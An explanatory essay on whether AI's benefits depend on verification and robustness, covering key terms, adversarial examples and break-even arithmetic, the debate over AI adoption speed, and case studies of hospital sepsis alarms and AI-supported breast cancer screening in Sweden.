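# Verification and robustness of AI systems as a condition for beneficial use

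## The claim that benefits depend on reliability, and the terms needed to test it

In engineering, verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Robustness is the system's ability to keep working acceptably when conditions change. Engineers apply both ideas to bridges, aircraft and ordinary software, and many researchers now try to apply them to artificial intelligence, where they fit less easily. Developers build a machine-learning system by adjusting a large mathematical function until its outputs match a collection of examples, instead of specifying its behavior line by line. They then have to find out what the function does with other inputs.

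Researchers, companies and funders often justify work on verification and robustness on practical grounds, saying that AI will bring its benefits only if systems reliably do what people intend. This claim can mean several things, and at least one of them is false.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is a well-known early statement of the claim that AI's benefits depend on its reliability. More than 8,000 people signed it, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They called the potential benefits huge and the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They recommended research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them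 to do". They gave no example of an unreliable system depriving anyone of a benefit.

Chongli Qin, a research scientist at DeepMind with a doctorate in bioinformatics, made a narrower claim that is easier to test. After a talk she gave when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was new, a listener asked what most held back the impact of machine learning in the life sciences. Qin called quality control "one of the biggest factors holding it back". She said researchers had raised the scores they cared about, but a medical system must also meet other requirements, such as reflecting uncertainty in its output when an input is unlike anything in its training data. This was an informed practitioner's off-the-cuff judgement, and she did not weigh quality control against other obstacles such as scarce data or slow trials. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder, has similarly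 argued that benefits are lost when people cannot trust AI.

### The vocabulary

Everyday speech runs together several ways in which a system can be dependable. An email spam filter is enough to pull them apart.

A *specification* is a statement, in words or mathematics, of what a system must and must not do. The filter's specification might require it to move unwanted mail to the junk folder and never move a message from anyone in the user's address book.

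*Verification* means showing that the system meets its specification. A programmer can prove that the filter follows the address-book rule. If the code checks the address book first and delivers every match, then no message from a listed sender can land in the junk folder, whatever it contains. This is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that covers every case within stated assumptions (here, that the code identifies senders correctly). The programmer cannot prove that the filter follows the rule about unwanted mail, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "unwanted". The developer has to try the filter on sample messages and count the mistakes.

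*Validation* means showing that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real purpose. A filter can obey both rules as its developer understood them and still hide a stranger's job offer. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sums up verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validation as "Did I build the right system?"

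*Reliability* is how often and how consistently a system does its task correctly in real use. For the filter, that is the share of a year's mail it sorts correctly in a real inbox, and whether it treats the same message the same way each time. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. A reliability figure therefore means little unless its conditions are stated.

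*Robustness* is the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those in training. The differences may be accidental or deliberate. An *adversarial input* is one altered on purpose to make the system fail. For example, a spammer may write "fr3e m0ney" to get past a filter, but a robust filter still catches it. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) class robustness as one component of reliability.

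*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. It can cause a system to fail even when nobody attacks it. For example, a company might train its filter on English office mail, then sell it to a family that writes in Portuguese. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a sepsis alert that works flawlessly in one hospital and fails in another because staffing or workflow differs.

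*Assurance* is the evidence and argument offered to others that a system is fit for a stated use. Before a law firm installs the filter, its IT manager will want test results and some reason to think they apply to the firm's own mail. If an excellent filter comes with no assurance, the manager cannot tell it from a bad one. This matters for the claim about benefits because a cautious buyer can respond only to the evidence of reliability.

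### Average accuracy and the worst case

Developers most often report accuracy on a test set, which is the share of correct answers on examples they held back from training. Suppose an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, gets 99% of 10,000 test photographs right. That result is good evidence of how it will perform on other photographs collected in the same way, but poor evidence of how badly it can perform in the worst case.

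Let *e(x)* be 1 when the system errs on input *x* and 0 when it does not. The error rate on a test set estimates the average of *e(x)* over the test distribution, so rare inputs barely affect it. A worst-case guarantee concerns the maximum of *e(x)* over every input in some permitted set, which is 1 if the system errs on any of them. If a system fails on every input in a class that makes up a millionth of the test distribution, those failures add only a millionth to the average. The same system could fail often at a new hospital where such inputs are common, or when an attacker sends them deliberately.

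In Qin's example, a state-of-the-art classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. Researchers then added a chosen disturbance, so slight that the new picture looked almost exactly like the old one, and the classifier became almost 100% confident that it showed a gibbon. An attacker can choose the disturbance to produce a different label, such as a bird or a vehicle. Researchers have also found single patterns that change the labels of most photographs they are added to. A test set of ordinary photographs contains no such disturbances, so the classifier's accuracy score does not measure this weakness.

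Developers cannot test every disturbance, so they search for bad cases instead. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and if each number is slightly raised, slightly lowered or left alone, the number of possible variants has more than 70,000 digits. In *adversarial training*, as Qin described it, the training program looks for the disturbance that most lowers the probability of the right label, then trains on the disturbed picture with its correct label. A variant of the method changes features that should be irrelevant. Applying it to skin tone in a classifier that distinguishes smiling from unsmiling faces cut the gap in accuracy between two groups from 33% to 3.8%. But when a search finds no failure, a better search might still find one, and Qin acknowledged that nobody had yet found a classifier that withstood such disturbances completely. ISO/IEC accordingly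 distinguish demonstrating robustness by statistical analysis from proving it.

Averages also hide inconsistency. Suppose two scheduling assistants each complete 90% of requests. One always fails on the same kind of request, such as those involving time zones, and its owner soon learns to handle those herself. The other fails at random, so its owner has to keep checking its work. Its chance of getting a daily task right ten days running is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a proposal by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their coauthors that developers of AI agents measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

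### Three readings of "condition"

On the *strict reading*, an unreliable system brings no benefit. A single useful but unreliable system refutes this, and such systems are not hard to find. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of error detection, where a doctor who has already reached a diagnosis asks a chatbot for a second opinion. If she can recognise a bad suggestion, she loses a minute or so, and a good one may save her from a mistake. The benefit depends on her competence at least as much as on the chatbot's. About 12% of doctors reported this use in an American Medical Association survey for 2024, up from 11% the year before.

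The *adoption reading* is closest to Qin's answer. It holds that where errors have serious consequences, people will not use a system until it is reliable, so its benefits go unrealized. MLCommons, an industry consortium, similarly describes a "significant reliability barrier" to wider business use of AI, though it develops AI benchmarks and so has some interest in this diagnosis. The adoption reading is an empirical claim about buyers and users, and it could be wrong in two ways. People may adopt unreliable systems anyway, or they may turn down reliable ones because they lack money, legal protection or credible evidence.

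On the *graded reading*, benefit grows with reliability, and there need not be a threshold. This is the most modest version of the claim and the hardest to refute, since a proper test would compare the same system, in the same job, at different levels of reliability. The claim is still not trivially true, because extra reliability on tasks nobody needs brings no benefit. NIST also warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict, so improving a system's performance in unusual conditions may worsen it in ordinary ones.

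NIST also calls being "valid and reliable" a necessary condition, but for trustworthiness rather than benefit. People can benefit greatly from tools they would be unwise to trust, provided they check the results.

None of these readings makes reliability *sufficient* for benefit, because a system can reliably carry out a bad intention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of a language model asked to write a persuasive email. The model has no information about whether the email will be used to advertise shoes or to trick an employee into giving up a password. If the user is a fraudster, a more reliable model is more useful for the fraud. Researchers use *alignment* for the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend, and in this sense the fraudster's model may be perfectly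 aligned. The open letter's phrase "what we want them to do" doesn't specify who "we" are.

### When use pays: an illustration

Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how the readings fit together. Suppose that each success brings a benefit *b*. Each failure that nobody catches costs *c*, while a failure that somebody catches in time brings nothing, good or bad. The system fails at a rate *p*, and people or other safeguards catch a share *d* of its failures. The expected value of one use is then

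(1 − p)b − p(1 − d)c

and this is above zero when

p < b / (b + (1 − d)c).

Let a success be worth 1 and an uncaught failure cost 1,000, a ratio that might suit a minor convenience with a small chance of serious injury. The highest failure rate at which use still pays depends heavily on checking:

| Share of failures caught | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.1% |
| 90% | about 1% |
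| 99% | about 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

Checking can therefore substitute for reliability. If checks catch 99% of failures, a system that fails once in twelve uses is still worth having, even in a job where it would do enormous harm unchecked. Low stakes also make a less reliable system worth using. If an uncaught failure does only 10 units of harm, the highest acceptable failure rate is about 9% with no checking.

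The expected value falls linearly as the failure rate rises, which is the graded reading. Past the break-even point the system does net harm, so something like the strict reading holds there, but where that point lies depends on the stakes and the safeguards as well as on the system. The adoption reading also assumes that people know roughly which side of the point they are on and act accordingly.

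The formula leaves out the cost of checking, which is often the main difficulty. If checking costs *k* per use, the limit becomes (b − k) / (b + (1 − d)c). When *k* is half of *b*, the value of a success, the 9% limit falls to about 4.5%. Once *k* reaches *b*, no failure rate is low enough. For a lawyer who must read every cited case in full to confirm a chatbot's memorandum, *k* may be close to *b*.

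To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 successive cases without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05. A limit of 9% requires only 32 such cases, but relying on that limit also requires evidence that the safeguards catch 99% of failures. To show that with the same confidence, the safeguards would have to catch 299 genuine failures in a row. Checking therefore moves much of the burden of proof from the machine to the checker, and a tired human checker may be harder to test than the machine. All these counts assume that the test cases resemble the cases in real use, so distribution shift can invalidate them.

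### Slow adoption, and whether it happens

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the link between reliability and adoption to explain how AI spreads in general. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, and that inventing a method is only an early step. Developers then have to build applications, individuals and firms have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Where errors have serious consequences, safety slows this process. Testers cannot anticipate every condition that a complex model will meet, so developers must learn from real use, but they cannot responsibly expand that use until the system is safe enough. They therefore have to gather experience in small rounds. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars went through a loop that was in many ways the same,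 but it took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap".

Their evidence comes partly from a list of about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes and make decisions about them, such as criminal risk or child maltreatment scores. They found that most of these still used simple, decades-old statistical models. They also cite a sepsis alarm that performed far worse in hospitals than in its maker's internal validation. From this they predict that diffusion will remain slow in high-consequence tasks. Regulation often enforces the limits on diffusion, and they want governments to regulate new high-consequence uses as these arise, though they say there are credible concerns that existing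 rules for high-risk AI are too onerous. They also expect that organisations, as a normal part of adopting any technology, will require a system to work reliably in less critical tasks before using it for consequential decisions. Qin recommended a similar procedure on a smaller scale, in which developers test for known requirements, try a small deployment, write new specifications for the problems it exposes, and only then expand slightly. She thinks nobody can truly know before deployment that testing has been adequate.

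The most damaging reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very fast. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital buys a sepsis model after long meetings and a formal decision, while a doctor can simply open a chatbot on her own phone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It says most of this happened without any institutional decision. More recent commentary in Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, also describes fast adoption. It reports that health care organisations deployed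 AI at more than twice the rate of the wider economy over two years, whereas electronic health records took ten years and $27 billion in federal incentives.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that deployment is not diffusion. Diffusion depends on how much people use a tool and for what, and most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. The medical association's survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but it counted the transcription of dictated notes as use. Malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation also still restrict the use of chatbots in patient care. This answer is partly persuasive, because the figures of 76% and 12% cannot describe the same behaviour and the trade publication's growth rates combine dictation with tumour detection. But the adoption reading still fails as a general law. Even if only a modest share of doctors consult a chatbot about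 diagnoses, that use is consequential, and it began before anyone had established the chatbot's reliability.

The break-even formula suggests one reason why. The user often bears only part of the loss when a system fails. Suppose a failure causes a total loss of 1,000, of which only 10 falls on the user. If no failures are caught, she breaks even at a failure rate of 9%, but the break-even rate for everyone together is 0.1%. At rates between these two, she gains by adopting a system that does net harm. Liability law and professional discipline narrow the gap by making her bear more of the loss. Where they are weak, adoption is poor evidence that a system is reliable enough to be worth having.

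The AI Futures Project also disputed that the learning loop must be slow. Human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades may only reflect how much data present systems need, and future systems may need less. That could well shorten the learning, but it would do less to shorten the demonstration of reliability. A tester who relies on counting failures needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, however quickly the system learned. Only a different kind of evidence, such as a proof or long experience with closely similar systems, would reduce that number.

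The disagreement depends partly on whether AI will soon take over AI research. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected this to happen within two to ten years and to remove most of the obstacles. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends his framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives, though he doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

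Waiting for reliability can also cause harm. The formula above compares using a system with doing nothing, but when a self-driving car isn't used, a person usually drives instead. The relevant threshold is then the human failure rate, adjusted for any difference in how bad the failures are. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Once a car passes that threshold, further delay leads to avoidable deaths, even if the car still falls short of the standard its engineers want.

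## Sepsis alarms in American hospitals

The sepsis alarm that Narayanan and Kapoor cite is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, and hundreds of them turned the model on before anyone outside the company had published an evaluation of its accuracy. A rival alarm, TREWS, has a better record, but the evidence for it is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest.

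Sepsis is an overwhelming immune reaction to an infection that damages tissue and can shut down organs. *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, reports that at least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early. CIDRAP says each hour of delay can cut survival by 8%, while Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a 4% rise in mortality per hour. But early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat also accompany many other illnesses, and clinicians often can't tell until later that a patient was becoming septic. An alarm can therefore save a life only if it reaches clinicians before they would have acted without it.

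### How a record becomes an alarm

Sepsis models use information that staff have already entered in the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. Epic's first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, a warning appears on the clinicians' screens. The score ranks patients by estimated risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. A lower threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

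### The Michigan validation

External validation means testing a model on data from places or times that its developer did not use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan. The study's definition of sepsis combined federal surveillance criteria with a second set of criteria, which required a diagnosis code plus recorded signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition, 2,552 stays, or 7%, involved sepsis.

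The Michigan researchers first measured how well the score ranked patients, using the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

The AUC does not depend on where a hospital sets its threshold. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the 2,552 septic ones. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that set off the alarm, was therefore 33%, and it missed the other 1,709 cases. Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients for each case of sepsis the model caught. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 460 cases, so the model caught about 1.8 times as many as chance.

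Eight is also the most favourable count, because it assumes that staff assess each patient once and ignore later alarms. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the figure is 109 if staff respond to every alarm and look for sepsis that begins within four hours.

Most of the 843 correct alarms were of little use to clinicians, who had already given antibiotics in good time. Only 183 concerned patients who had not received timely antibiotics. By that count, staff would assess 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alarm might have sped up. Epic disputed the study's conclusions and pointed to the same 183 people as patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

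Epic's defence is reasonable if nurses treat the thirty-eighth alarm as seriously as the first. If an assessment takes ten minutes (an invented figure), 38 of them take a little over six hours, which is not much time to spend for a fair chance of saving a life. But staff who have answered many false alarms tend to slow down or stop answering, which hospitals call *alarm fatigue* or alert fatigue. The 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model. If Michigan's staff had responded to a random 13% of alarms, they would have reached about 24 of the 183 patients.

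### Why the model fell short of its developer's figures

Part of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic labelled past cases as septic or not using billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in essence built a model of "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides differed over the definition. This was mainly a failure of validation, in the sense of building the wrong thing. The model roughly met its specification, so further checks against that specification would not have exposed the problem.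 A later study by Cull and colleagues, which also defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's own range.

The original model also used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score could rise because of the decision it was supposed to prompt. Dutta and colleagues describe a test by Kamran and colleagues, who discarded every score the model produced after treatment had begun. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Some fall was to be expected, because clinicians treat the obvious cases first and leave the model with the harder ones. Still, a hospital gains very little from an alarm that ranks patients no better than chance before treatment, when the ranking could still change their care.

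Distribution shift, both between hospitals and over time, is another problem. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse at the hospitals with the most to gain from a good alarm, those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

The pandemic changed the mix of patients within each hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the number of patients fell by 35%, so those who remained were sicker on average. If daily alerts had stayed at 953, the drop in patient numbers alone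 would have raised the share to about 14%, but daily alerts rose to 1,363. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

The researchers did not measure accuracy during this period, and COVID-19 can also cause organ failure, so the extra alerts may have been right more often than the nurses thought. But hospitals had designed their response to the alarm for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could lead staff to give unsuitable care.

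### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which the company Bayesian Health now sells. TREWS also monitors the patient's record continuously, but its developers gave more thought to what happens after the alarm. They worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors throughout, and the commercial version lists the clinical factors that may have contributed to each alarm, so a clinician can judge whether it makes sense. At one 285-bed hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed checklist of inflammation and organ-failure criteria.

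Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS at five hospitals, across more than 764,000 patient encounters by CIDRAP's count. Among patients with sepsis, those whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly were 18% less likely to die in hospital than the others. This is a relative reduction, so if 15% of the others died, about 12% of those with prompt confirmation would have.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a slow response. Clinicians responded as they normally would, and the alerts they confirmed quickly may have differed from the rest in ways that also affect survival. For example, a patient with textbook symptoms gets a quick confirmation and is also easier to treat, and a well-staffed ward is faster at everything, including answering alerts. The bias could also run the other way, if staff hurried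 to the sickest patients. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the record, but the record usually leaves out things like a nurse's hunch or a chaotic night shift.

Even with perfect adjustment, the comparison would concern only the effect of responding promptly to an alert, because TREWS was monitoring both groups. It does not show how many of a hospital's patients would survive if the hospital bought the system. A trial that randomly assigned patients or wards, as Swedish researchers did with patients in breast cancer screening, could answer that question.

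There is little randomised evidence on sepsis alarms. The 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covered 11 studies, three of which measured what happened in real care rather than just diagnostic accuracy. One of the three was a randomised trial of a different machine-learning alarm at a single centre in Thailand. With the alarm, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% without it. Faster antibiotics should save lives, but that is an inference from other studies.

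### The newer evidence

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. It replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with the old version running silently alongside. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. When thresholds were set so that each version caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the old one.

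This is a real improvement, but it leaves hospitals with much work to do. To catch 60% of cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a setting copied from elsewhere could easily be wrong. Staff would still have to answer or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within 12 hours. The model also gives no dependable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 30% of septic patients at Michigan met the definition of sepsis before it could produce a dependable score. Including those patients lowers the share of Michigan's septic patients flagged in advance from 60% to about 42%.

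Two other evaluations in 2026 found that the result depends heavily on how researchers measure performance. Dutta and colleagues ran the new model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used, and the number of septic encounters ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Unlike the old model, the new one generally remained accurate when they counted only scores from before treatment. However, under the definition used to train the model, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

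Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local retraining at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. When they evaluated it the usual way, using only each patient's highest score, it had an AUC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for every true one. But this method leaves out false alarms that patients set off long before they became septic. When the researchers scored each prediction separately, as a nurse on duty would see them, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, a common remedy for alarm fatigue, could mute a true alarm that followed a false one, and it lowered the AUC to 0.53.

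The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the commercial version of TREWS on April 30, 2026, in a letter to Bayesian Health (FDA, 2026). Clearance means the agency judged the system substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In the supporting study, which Innolitics (2026) reproduces, the system flagged 185 of 233 septic encounters (79.4%) at four hospitals. The company missed its goal of showing, with 95% confidence, a rate above 80%, but the agency accepted the evidence as a whole. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so the 79.4% does not measure early warning.

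Only 11.7% of the individual flags were correct, largely because sepsis is rare. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and an alarm catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It flags 24 patients with sepsis and 97 without, so about four in five flagged patients don't have sepsis, even though the alarm is fairly accurate. Repeated flags for the same patient lower the share of correct flags further.

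| System and place | Septic patients caught | Flagged patients per case caught |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version, Michigan | 33% | about 8 |
| Epic, second version, four health systems | 60% (set by the researchers) | 4 to 8 |
| Epic, second version, Mass General Brigham | 82% | about 9 |
| Epic, second version, Tufts | 62% | about 7 |
| TREWS, four hospitals | 79% | about 5 |

The studies defined sepsis differently and had different proportions of septic patients, so small differences between the rows mean little. The first row still stands out because the original model caught far fewer cases for a similar amount of checking.

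### Which reading of "condition" fits

The way hospitals buy sepsis software does not fit the adoption reading, on which people hold back until a system is reliable. Epic's first model spread without independent evidence, and hospitals kept using it after published evidence showed that it performed poorly. An Epic spokesperson told the health care journalist Anuja Vaidya that most of the older studies critics cite concern its first-generation models. Yet by Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original sepsis model, while 95 used the new one. TREWS also spread before its clearance. Seven months before that clearance, Cleveland Clinic (2025) had Bayesian Health's software running in 13 hospitals and was already extending it to more.

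The adoption reading better fits what happened on the wards. Nurses and doctors could not uninstall the alarms, but many ignored them. A hospital may therefore count as an adopter while its patients get almost none of the benefit. The people who chose the software did not have to answer its alerts, so they had less reason to notice how often it was wrong.

TREWS is a likely counterexample to the strict reading, on which an unreliable system brings no benefit. Most of its flags are false, but the best available evidence suggests that patients do better when clinicians respond to them promptly. Clinicians can discard false flags with modest effort, provided there are not too many. The counterexample remains unproven because there has been no randomised trial.

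The remaining reading, the graded one, fits best. Wong, Currey and colleagues came close to testing it when they compared a less reliable and a more reliable model doing the same job for the same patients, but they did not measure whether fewer of those patients died. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study suggesting that Epic's alarm improved outcomes. In that study, Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alarm was introduced. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and an alarm can lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alarm saves nobody. Better sepsis models probably save more lives, but nobody has yet shown this for the most widely used one.

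## Breast cancer screening with AI in Sweden

Swedish researchers have tested AI-supported breast cancer screening in a randomised trial, which most sepsis alarms have not had. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), radiologists working with AI found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and they needed far fewer readings. The trial produced this evidence even though nobody had formally proved anything about the software.

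Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one, because either may overlook a cancer. By one estimate, the second reading finds an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or one additional cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so it would help to know which mammograms need the second reading.

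### How the trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and all but 172 took part. Once the images were in the hospital's archive, a random-number generator assigned each examination to AI-supported or standard reading.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara analysed the images first. Its maker, the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10 and is designed to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. From a score of 8 upwards, the program also marked suspicious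 spots, which radiologists switched on only after reading the images without them. It flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. If the software failed to analyse an examination, two radiologists read it in the usual way.

In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The second could see the first's assessment, as is normal in that region. The same 16 radiologists worked on both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, but the women did not know which group they were in.

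Lång and colleagues worried that a single reader would miss cancers, so they planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with a usual rate of about 5. The AI group's detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings. Assuming 50 examinations an hour, they estimated that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time.

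### More cancers found, and why that is not enough

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported results for all the women. Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group, a 29% higher detection rate with AI. The number of false alarms, meaning women recalled who turned out not to have cancer, was almost the same (772 with AI and 765 without). The reduction in readings remained 44%.

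A higher detection rate can reflect *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused the woman problems. Finding such a cancer exposes her to treatment she does not need. Lång and colleagues note that an older generation of computer aids seemed to find more *in situ* cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, without finding more invasive ones. Those aids also raised false alarms, and their use in screening could not be justified.

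The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. If AI catches dangerous cancers early, fewer should be diagnosed between screenings, whereas finding additional harmless cancers would not change that number.

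*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

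The AI procedure did meet the researchers' goal, which was *non-inferiority*. Most trials test whether a new method is better than the old one, but a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. This makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, such as saving radiologists' time. The MASAI researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so the AI procedure narrowly passed. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women screened. Deciding whether that risk is worth taking for 44% fewer readings requires a value judgement as well as statistics.

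Gommers and colleagues also reported that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so screening caught 338 of about 420 cancers with AI and 262 of about 355 without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

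Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings. That left 65 more known cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have put about equal numbers in each group and chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap. Many of the extra cancers probably had counterparts in the control group that nobody had yet found. Some of those will be found at the next screening, which means AI detected their counterparts earlier. Others may never cause harm. Detecting either kind raises the percentage of cancers caught, so the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% probably overstates the benefit to patients.

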